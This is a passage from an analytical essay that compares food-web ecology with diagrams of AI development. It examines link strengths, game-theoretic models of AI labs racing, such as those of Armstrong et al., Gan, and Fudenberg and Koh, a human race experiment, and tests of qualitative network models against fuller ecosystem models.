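Uneven link strengths explain this. A predator with many kinds of prey eats only a little of each, so a well-connected web has many weak links and a few strong ones. In the most complex webs, the typical link was several orders of magnitude weaker than the strongest. An indirect route is strong only if every link along it is strong. If 1 link in 20 is strong and the strong ones are scattered at random, a three-link route has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being strong throughout, compared with 1 in 8 if half of all links are strong. The well-connected web has more indirect routes, but hardly any of them matter. It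 also has more pairs of species that are directly linked, and the direct effect more often determines the direction of the net effect.

Iles and Novak tested this explanation by moving link strengths from one web to another without changing the diagrams. Webs became more predictable when they received strengths from larger, better-connected webs, especially if the receiving web also had many connections. The uneven strengths therefore explain at least part of the advantage.

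They also tried getting only the strongest 5% of links right, leaving errors of up to tenfold in all the others. This helped most in large, well-connected webs. In earlier work by Novak, Wootton and colleagues, correcting even the strongest half of the links had made little difference when the rest were poorly known. Link strengths in those webs didn't follow body size, so the weaker half together still had considerable influence.

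In large webs with few connections, however, predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss, and real food webs seem to become more sparsely connected as they get larger. Iles and Novak suggest that large webs may only look sparse because ecologists overlook weak links, but they don't have the data to show it. Bruce Menge's 1995 analysis of experiments on 18 rocky shores offers some indirect support. Larger webs had more indirect effects, but those effects had no more influence on how the species responded than in smaller webs.

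Merging similar species or dropping weak links may therefore make a model worse at predicting directions, because it changes how uneven the link strengths are. A diagram of AI development could have the same problem if it combines all labs into one variable and all governments into another, which is the obvious way to keep it manageable.

Geography can also weaken indirect effects. Mougi (2017), in *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs*, simulated webs of 20 species in up to 12 habitats, with animals moving between them. Moderate movement made the effects of a local disturbance easier to predict, because part of the disturbance spread to other habitats before it could travel along the indirect routes. With too much movement, the habitats behaved like one large web and the effects were no longer easier to predict.

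Countries that exchange researchers, chips and investment might resemble such habitats. If so, the effect of a national AI law on that country's own labs could be easier to predict than it would be in a closed economy. But Mougi studied only local disturbances, not global ones. Someone worried about catastrophic risk also needs to know what happens in the other countries the disturbance spreads to.

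### Choosing what to measure

If a few links matter most, researchers should measure those first, but they need to know the links' strengths to work out which ones matter. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, address this by working in rounds. They start with rough estimates of everything and use them to identify the most important species. Then they measure one of those species accurately, update the model, and choose again.

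They score each species on its influence, which is how strongly other species tend to respond when it is disturbed, and its sensitivity, which is how strongly it tends to respond to disturbances elsewhere. Few species score highly. On average, about 19% of the species in a web were in the top 30% of the range for influence, and about 15% were for sensitivity.

Aufderheide and colleagues simulated webs of 50 species in which every estimate began with a typical error of 10%, and measuring a species cut its errors to 2%. When they chose which species to measure by the product of each one's influence and sensitivity, they could predict about as well after measuring ten species as after measuring 30 to 40 at random.

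The test is easier than anything in AI because all the signs were correct from the start and an error of 10% is small. If the first estimates are badly wrong, they may lead researchers to measure the wrong things. The score reflects how closely the whole pattern of responses matched the true one, so it doesn't show how many directions were right.

An example from Panama better shows how the method performs with poor data. Aufderheide and colleagues modelled the arrival of a predatory fish, the peacock bass, in Gatun Lake. They estimated the strengths of the links between species from general rules about body size. The model predicted the right direction of change for nine of the lake's 12 groups of species. Two of the three it got wrong, a seabird and a group of small fish, were among those it had identified as especially sensitive.

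The most valuable measurements were of long-lived top predators that eat many kinds of prey, especially how their death rate and feeding change as they become more numerous. These quantities largely determine a species' self-damping. Koslicki and Novak likewise found that in their four-species web, errors in self-damping generally reversed more predicted directions than errors in the links between species.

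People who draw diagrams of AI development usually concentrate on the arrows between variables. If AI resembles these food webs, they should pay at least as much attention to how quickly investment, public alarm or new rules fade without support. The small AI model sets all four of its fade rates to 1 without evidence.

Which links to measure also depends on the decision. Funding safety research lowers the equally weighted risk index in the small model if *e* + *ab* is less than 1 + *cd*. With *e* at 0.5, *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.5, the left side is 0.9. The right side is always more than 1 because *c* and *d* are positive. Someone who knew the strengths *e*, *a* and *b* could therefore predict the direction knowing only the signs of the other three links and that the system is stable.

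Those measurements would be useless for deciding whether to cut compute, because only *c* and *f* matter for that decision. Researchers looking for "the most important links in AI" would need to say which decision the links were important for.

### Is influence in AI concentrated in a few links?

A few large companies supply much of the money and many of the chips for AI. Google and Nvidia, for example, provide chips to AI labs and own shares in some of them, so they gain from both the labs' orders and the labs' growth.

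The strength of a link is how much one variable changes in response to another, so a large company does not necessarily create a strong link. A lab that has committed to paying for most of its planned infrastructure, as Dina reports Anthropic has, would keep paying even if progress stalled. A very large buyer of compute may therefore contribute little to the link from pace to compute when progress slows. The presence of a few large companies is thus not enough to show that AI development resembles the predictable food webs, which have a few strong links and many weak ones.

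Uneven link strengths also help predict the direction only if the strongest routes push in the same direction. Suppose that in the licensing sketch, delay and the investment attracted by trust are both very strong and everything else is negligible. These two effects oppose each other, so an analyst could ignore every other link and still not know whether licensing slows companies down. Contested AI policies may well usually be like this, since people would have less to disagree about if one effect dominated.

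We also have no reason to expect the pattern in food webs to carry over automatically to AI development. It arises in food webs because a predator can eat only so much, and body size sets the limit. AI companies have limited budgets too, but they can raise more money, and a single government order can affect all of them at full strength. Nobody has measured the distribution of link strengths in AI.

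Longterm Wiki's map can't fill the gap. It lists 14 links among 22 parameters, about 3% of those possible, which is sparser than the sparsest webs Iles and Novak set out to build. As in food webs, many weak links may be missing. The map also appears to score a strong link as 3, which leaves no room for strengths that differ a hundredfold or more.

Concentration could make prediction harder. The strength of the link between a predator and its prey is an average over thousands of animals, so it changes slowly. If one company buys much of the compute, the strength of the link from pace to compute may depend on a decision by its board, which can change once the board sees what regulators are planning.

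## The view that incentives must be modelled, not only arrows

When a lab's board changes its mind, the arrow that represents the lab's response can change sign as well as strength. Whether a lab speeds up or slows down after a rival's breakthrough depends on how much the winner stands to gain, how many other labs are competing, and what the lab expects them to do next. Economists who model AI races therefore start with these incentives. They write down what each lab gains by winning and loses in a catastrophe, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own. They derive the arrows from this calculation, and some of them reverse when the prize or the number of rivals changes.

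### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) presents a model that much of the later work on AI races refers back to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does.

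A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 the rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth safety × enmity. But the team wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

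safety = μ / (*n* × enmity)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
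| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows because it removes the reasons to skimp on safety. A team that knows it is weak does so to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does so to stay ahead. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the level of enmity and on μ.

The effect of extra teams can also reverse. When each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% if μ is 5. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and when capability matters a lot, the best of five teams is rarely weak. The sign on an arrow from "number of labs" to "risk" would therefore depend on μ.

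*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revisits the finding about information and identifies two opposing effects. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn that they are close.

### When extra resources make firms less safe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of safety for a team is losing ground in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom once it arrives.

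They also find a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from reaching AGI, while with more, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explains, as reported by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it had taken part. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But the effect on the risk of doom, given that someone reaches AGI, changes sign at the critical number, and when there are fewer firms, extra resources can lower that risk.

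A simplified race, which is not their model but has the same reversal, shows how this can happen. Each of *n* firms puts a share *x* of its resources *R* into speed and the rest into safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of *Rx* per year, and if it gets there first, the chance of doom is also *x*. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and doom costs every firm 1. If firms discount the future at rate *r*, a firm's expected payoff is:

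[*x*(1 − *x*) − the sum of *x*² over all firms] / [the sum of *x* over all firms + *r*/*R*]

When every firm makes its best choice and all choose the same *x*, that share satisfies:

(3*n* − 1)*x*² − (*n* − 1 − 4*r*/*R*)*x* − *r*/*R* = 0

| Number of firms | Risk of doom with scarce resources (*r*/*R* = 2) | Risk of doom with 20 times as much (*r*/*R* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.3% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
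| 6 | 26.6% | 29.1% |

The critical number of firms is three, at which AGI is worth nothing on average to each firm, because each has a 25% chance of gaining 1 from it and a 25% chance of losing 1. With two firms, each looks forward to AGI, and impatience tempts it to spend on speed. Extra resources shorten the wait and reduce the reason to hurry, so both firms put a larger share into safety. With six firms, each would rather delay AGI, which restrains its spending on speed. When all six have ample resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one of them does, so this restraint weakens.

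A limit on compute could therefore have opposite effects on this risk in a concentrated industry and a crowded one. It would delay AGI in both, and the extra time might be worth having even where the limit makes each firm less careful.

### Eighteen months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan compares three competing labs with the same labs under a common rule. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research as it moves from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they use 50%, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint profit, they use 0.06%, finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

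The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then adjusts the value of a head start until that becomes their best choice. The model therefore provides no evidence that labs will race at this speed. It shows how strong the incentives would have to be if they did, and how much slower the labs would go if they acted together.

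A lab in the model slows down until another month of delay no longer removes enough danger to be worth the wait. The least it will accept for a month is its hurdle:

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's final value (0.5), and *κ* is the advantage of arriving early. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

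With three racing labs, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. The 0.75% is three times the discount rate, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The 7.5% comes from the prize, which a lab can win from the others by arriving sooner. Under a common rule, they all arrive together and one of them wins anyway, so the prize gives them no reason to hurry.

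Labs use 0.33% of their compute for research when the prize for speed is removed, and 3.1% when each lab instead counts all the danger from its own research. Neither the prize nor the neglect of danger to others is enough on its own to produce a race in which labs use 50%, because neglecting that danger increases the effect of everything a lab gains from speed.

The number of labs matters too. Two labs would spend 11% on research and four would spend 95%, the maximum. But these figures assume an additional lab doesn't increase the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each new lab brings its own danger, the incentive from the prize peaks at three labs, and adding a fourth can make every lab slower. The chance of catastrophe still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more labs that could cause one.

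### The value of a month

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers *H*. It can be negative. Safety researchers learn more during the delay, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but the existing models are also dangerous and remain in use for another month.

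At the racing speed, the extra knowledge adds 10.8% a month and the extra exposure subtracts 2.6%, leaving the 8.3% that the hurdle has to match (figures are rounded). If the race took nine months instead of 18, exposure would subtract 6.4%, because the same total danger would be spread over less time. If safety researchers learned nothing, only the exposure would remain, so the value of a month would be negative at every speed and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

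In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40% because of what is learned during it. The pause adds about 0.02 to the hazard through exposure, but the knowledge gained cuts the rest of the hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Gan chose the rate of learning to produce the 40%, which is another figure from the AI Futures Project, so the benefit of a pause is also an assumption.

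Under the same formulas, if hardware also stops growing during the pause, a short pause lowers total danger if it comes before about month 16 and raises it if it comes later. By then the models are dangerous to keep running, and too little of the race is left for new knowledge to make much difference. Anyone drawing a single arrow from "delay" to "risk" would have to say when the delay happens and how fast safety research progresses.

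### What rivals do when one lab slows down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if:

prize / stake > *N*(*N* − 2)

The stake is what a lab keeps if it loses the contest but no catastrophe happens. With two labs, the right side of the inequality is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times the stake, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

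A lab's restraint improves its rivals' odds of winning. The rivals then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful. But when at least three labs are racing, a lab whose odds improve also gains more from each further month of lead. The first effect dominates when the prize is large, so the two models conflict only when there are at least three labs and the prize is modest.

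Gan's main example has three labs and a prize three times the stake, which is exactly on the boundary, so rivals ignore a small slowdown but respond to a large one. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

Knowing the size of the prize and the number of rivals may still not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, measured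 as a disaster rate, compares with two thresholds:

| Danger of racing | Possible outcomes from a tied start |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race |
| Between the two thresholds | Both race, or both keep pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Both keep pace with safety research |

The lower threshold is what a firm gives up when both slow down, since it loses its own extra growth but is spared its rival's. The upper threshold is what it gives up by slowing down alone. (The table describes strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions.)

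In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. A firm with a small lead has to decide whether to slow down. If it expects its rival to catch up and then stay level with safety research, it slows down. If it expects its rival to keep racing, slowing down earns it 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing, so it races. The profits and the danger are the same in both cases. Whether the firm slows down or races depends on what it believes about its rival, and no measurement of the links would reveal that belief.

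The same economists get a similar result when stopping is permanent (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). If the danger is low compared with the profits, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. If the danger is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too. When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, neither wants to stop first, so both may race until disaster.

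Some accounts of competition between countries treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* rejects this view and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The research organisation RAND is less hopeful. Its model of countries deciding whether to accelerate suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration, though RAND notes that the model doesn't capture all the complexity of present-day racing.

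### Secrecy and open publication

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew least. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, labs slow down to the pace of the common rule. No lab can get ahead, so moving faster no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each lab takes into account all the danger its research adds.

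The result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. A lab that delays keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to rush that research. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the published findings.

Secrecy is also harmful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but there the reason is that it lets a firm race ahead before its rival notices. If a firm's new models stay hidden for a year and safety research advances at half the firm's top speed, the firm can secretly build a half-year lead. The longer models stay hidden, the more tempting it is to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms, such as those from the research group METR, could shorten the delay.

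These results differ from Armstrong and colleagues' largely because firms can do more with the information. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once. They can use what they learn about a rival to judge whether cutting corners would benefit them, but they can't respond later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can answer a rival's sprint with one of their own, and this threat keeps both slow.

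Information can still do harm, however, even when firms are able to respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because its rival will soon see that it has stopped and can follow. But faster detection also means that a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. A rule requiring labs to disclose their progress could therefore reduce or increase risk, depending on whether it reveals who is ahead or who has slowed down, and on how quickly the others can react.

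### The White House Accord

The US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

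Gan concludes that the four commitments will not slow the race in the model, because every lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Making them law would not change this unless the law also limited speed. A voluntary promise to go slowly would not last either, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

The accord could still reduce risk by leading companies to do more safety work. Gan tests a generous version of this, in which every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. The labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

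These percentages depend on the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe and the assumed racing speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, or the race took less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* would make labs choose to spend half their compute on research, so the calibration would fail. When Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the benefit of the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

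The conclusion that the accord won't slow the race also depends on audits taking no time. If an outside auditor holds up a training run, the accord delays the labs directly, as regulation does in the small AI model. Gan's result shows only that labs would have no new reason to choose a slower pace.

### An experiment with human players

Game theorists assume that players work out their best choice, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an AI race game online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

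Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

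The rules give players different reasons to take risks at different levels of danger. The next table shows the average points for a player who makes the same choice in every round of a race that lasts nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Rival always Safe: play Safe | Rival always Safe: play Unsafe | Rival always Unsafe: play Safe | Rival always Unsafe: play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
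| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival, as do firms facing high danger in *Racing to Ruin*. Real players could also switch between the two choices during the race, which the table doesn't show.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and players who liked risk in a separate test didn't choose Unsafe more often. After seeing the early results, the researchers added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, and Unsafe choices were more common there than in the other two. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion both show more Unsafe choices at 10%. This fits the table, because the better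 reply to each kind of rival is the same at 60% and 90% but different at 10%.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player would do. For a player who had last chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against treating them as causal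 evidence.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people act less safely. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. The experiment does support the assumption that people adjust how safely they act to what a competitor does, which a fixed arrow from "competition" to "caution" would leave out.

### Do the models get clear answers by leaving things out?

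Race models have few variables, and a model can give a definite answer only because it omits the opposing effect. Longterm Wiki's list of links had this problem because it contained no backfire paths. Gan's model has no legislators, and its compute grows at the same rate however fast the labs progress. Gan acknowledges that it also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race.

Some omissions matter more than others. If slower progress also discouraged investment in compute, a common rule would slow the labs further, so adding that link would strengthen Gan's result. The effect of adding customer revenue is harder to predict, because labs could earn more either by moving compute from research to serving customers or by rushing out a better model.

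Adding a motive to a model can also reverse its answer. In most race models, competition makes firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can have this effect, but that firms may also delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments.

The models differ on whether danger discourages racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more danger makes it easier for two firms to stay slow. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the race and widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI at an expected loss. In Tan's model, the harm from catastrophe appears in both firms' payoffs and cancels out when a firm decides whether to move first. Tan suggests making developers liable for damage, or sharing the prize, to change that decision.

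Both answers could be right in different races. A firm with a clear lead can make everyone safer by slowing down, because nobody else is close to the dangerous frontier. That is roughly Fudenberg and Koh's situation. If three labs are level, one lab's pause removes little of the danger, so each lab has much less reason to hold back. A prediction of how labs will react to alarming evidence should therefore account for how close together they are. A signed graph that combines all labs into one variable, as the small AI model does, can't represent the distance between them.

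Incentive models can still help estimate *e*, the effect of safety research on pace, which is the small model's most doubtful link. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes 25% more productive, racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of compute because going fast has become less dangerous. This shift cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. Pace rises there with the square root of research compute, so progress becomes about 11% faster, which corresponds to an *e* of a little under 0.5.

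In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety research can lead firms to slow down. Suppose the danger is a constant 0.3, with *α* at 2 and *β* at 1. If *g*, the speed of safety research, is 0.5, the lower threshold is 0.5 and the firms race at full speed. If *g* rises to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms could instead agree to go at 0.8, because matching the speed of safety research now means giving up less speed. But if they were already keeping pace with safety research, the same improvement would speed them up.

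If the small model's other strengths stay the same, funding safety research raises the risk index only when *e* is above 0.8. Gan's figure is below that, and so is the negative *e* of firms that stop racing. But Gan's figure covers only the speed that labs add because they feel safer. Safety research may also speed labs up by making models more useful, and adding about 0.3 to Gan's figure for that effect would bring *e* to the threshold.

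## Do sign-only models agree with fuller models and with observation?

Gan could estimate *e* only by assuming most of the quantities behind it. Even without those assumptions, someone can draw a diagram of plus and minus arrows, give the arrows random strengths thousands of times, and see whether each effect is usually positive or negative. Ecologists call this a qualitative network model, and fisheries scientists increasingly use such models to give advice. Several teams have compared these models' predictions with those of more detailed models, and a few with what happened in nature. Agreement is mostly poor, though some mismatches come from how the researchers set up their comparisons.

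### How to run a qualitative network model

Melbourne-Thomas, Constable and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Paradigms of Ecosystem Change under Climate Warming in Antarctica*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw the signed graph and mark any links that may not exist. The computer will try the graph with and without them.
2. Give every link a random strength, such as any number between 0 and 1 with equal probability.
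3. Test whether the resulting community matrix is stable, and discard it if it isn't.
4. If someone has already observed how the real system responded to an earlier press, discard any matrix that gets that response wrong. This step is optional.
5. Apply the press, calculate the net effects from −A⁻¹, and record which variables rise and which fall.
6. Repeat many times and count how often each variable rose.

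When the six links in the small AI model vary independently between 0 and 1, about four draws in 1,000 are unstable. Stricter rules lower pace in 75% of the stable draws, which matches the earlier estimate.

Discarding unstable draws can shift the count. In every unstable draw of the small model, the route from regulation through safety research is stronger than the delay, so discarding these draws favours the conclusion that regulation slows the labs. The shift is tiny here, but it could matter in a larger diagram where most draws fail the stability test.

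### Why 80% of draws is not an 80% chance

A variable's rise in 80% of the draws would mean an 80% chance of a rise in the real system only if the diagram were correct and the random numbers reflected how likely each strength is. Analysts usually choose the range from 0 to 1 because they know nothing about the strengths, so the percentage partly depends on that choice.

In the small AI model, regulation lowers pace in 75% of draws when the delay *d* is drawn from 0 to 1, but in only about 55% when *d* is drawn from 0 to 0.5, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about regulation. Leaving out the doubtful link from safety research to pace removes the opposing route and raises the share to 100%, so unanimous draws can mean that the analyst left something out.

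Running more draws reduces only the counting error, so it doesn't help with either problem. When the true share is 60%, that error is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 draws and 1 point for 10,000. To turn the share into a probability, someone would have to collect many past predictions with about 80% agreement and check how many came true.

Some ecologists want to stop counting draws altogether. *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information* (Han, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) looks instead for logical rules governing how species respond. It applies both methods to the management of feral cats and black rats on Christmas Island. Counting draws gave ambiguous answers, while the logical rules suggested that controlling cats alone could harm native species and that controlling rats as well would reduce the danger. This is more useful to a manager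 than percentages near 50, but it still depends on the diagram being right.

### One ecosystem at six levels of detail

Tam, Lucey and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison with a fuller model, in *Is there a “sweet spot” of model complexity for qualitative models*. They simplified an existing quantitative model of the western Scotian Shelf and the Bay of Fundy, off eastern Canada, to 27 groups of organisms and one fishery. To allow for uncertainty in the data, they drew 40,000 sets of parameter values. All the groups survived 50 simulated years in only 1,153 sets, and the team used the first 1,000 of these.

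They then made six sign-only versions of the same food web. They scored each link from −1 to +1, based on how much of a predator's diet the prey supplies and how much of the prey's mortality the predator causes. One version kept every link, and the other five dropped links weaker than 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. Even the sparsest version contained all 28 elements, though small pelagic (open-water) fish, which many predators eat, went from 18 links to three.

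In the quantitative model, Tam and colleagues raised or lowered one element by 10%, held it there for 90 years, and treated changes of less than 2% in the other elements as no response. They ran each sign-only version 1,000 times. In both kinds of model, they counted an element as rising, falling or unchanged if more than 600 of the 1,000 runs agreed. Otherwise, they counted it as mixed.

| Element pressed | Response in the quantitative model | Closest sign-only versions |
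|---|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | All groups move in the direction of the press | Links below 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 removed |
| Small pelagic fish | Large pelagic fish, sharks, seals and the fishery follow; most others barely change | Links below 0.4 or 0.5 removed |
| Fishing | More fishing reduces some groups | Links below 0.4 or 0.5 removed |
| Seals | No other element responds | All versions with weak links removed |

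The version with every link agreed poorly with the quantitative model for phytoplankton, small pelagic fish and fishing, and many of its results were mixed. The paper is inconsistent about how well this version did for seals. The best level of detail depended on which element Tam and colleagues pressed, though they had expected one intermediate level to work best throughout. None of the six versions reproduced the uniform response to phytoplankton.

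One problem is that a sign-only model cannot represent an effect that is real but negligible. It gives a net effect of zero only where no route connects two elements or where the routes cancel exactly. When every link is included, routes connect most elements, so a group that changes by 1% in the quantitative model will usually be classed as rising, falling or mixed. Removing links removes routes and produces zeros, which count as agreement wherever the quantitative model also shows no response. The sparsest versions did well with small pelagic fish and fishing partly because their zeros matched this lack of response.

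Tam and colleagues generally recommend keeping links with a strength of at least 0.2, because that version gave the fewest neutral or mixed results. That doesn't make it the most accurate version. An analyst would also need to know the link strengths to apply the rule, and people often build sign-only models because they don't know them.

Tam and colleagues compared the sign-only models with a fuller model rather than with observations of the ecosystem. They left the fuller model's settings for how predators respond to changes in prey at their default values, which tend to stabilise the results, although other values can change them dramatically. Both kinds of model also used the same diet data, so an error in that data could make both wrong. Close agreement would have shown that the signs capture what the fuller model contains, but not that either model could predict what happens off Nova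 Scotia.

### Workshop diagrams of the North Sea

Tam and colleagues derived their diagrams from a finished model, so they knew the links matched. Diagrams of AI development are more like those in *Testing management scenarios for the North Sea ecosystem* (Olsen, Tomczak and colleagues, 2023), which compares diagrams drawn at workshops with two quantitative models. Scientists drew one diagram for each of four parts of the North Sea region, in most cases with managers or other stakeholders. The researchers ran each diagram with 100 random draws and counted how many of the elements it shared with a quantitative model moved in the same direction in both.

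| Region | Variables and links in the diagram | Fishing stopped | Fishing halved | Fishing up 25% | Fishing up 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern North Sea | 22 and 47 | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Norwegian Trench | 28 and 68 | 58% | 45% | 17% | 18% |
| Skagerrak | 36 and 117 | 47% | 44% | 31% | 38% |
| Kattegat | 63 and 174 | 47% | 29% | 21% | 31% |

In a further test for the Kattegat, the two models agreed on 8% of the elements when the number of seals doubled and on 27% when it rose tenfold.

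The simplest diagram agreed least, but Olsen and colleagues attributed this to what it left out. The Dutch participants who drew it, mostly managers, had focused on management objectives and human activities and included little about fish or their food. More detail did not reliably improve agreement. The Kattegat diagram was by far the largest, but when fishing stopped it agreed no better than the much smaller Norwegian Trench diagram. The people who drew the Kattegat diagram had run out of time to tidy it.

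These figures probably understate how well the diagrams could do, because the diagrams and the quantitative models often simulated different conditions. The diagrams simulated a change in all fishing, while the quantitative models changed only bottom trawling. Three of the diagrams covered one part of the sea but were compared with a model of the whole sea. The scenario with 75% more fishing assumed a warmer climate than the others. In the Skagerrak comparison, sand eel and whiting each increased in one of the quantitative model's two scenarios of increased fishing and decreased in the other. Olsen and colleagues think the climate assumption may explain this.

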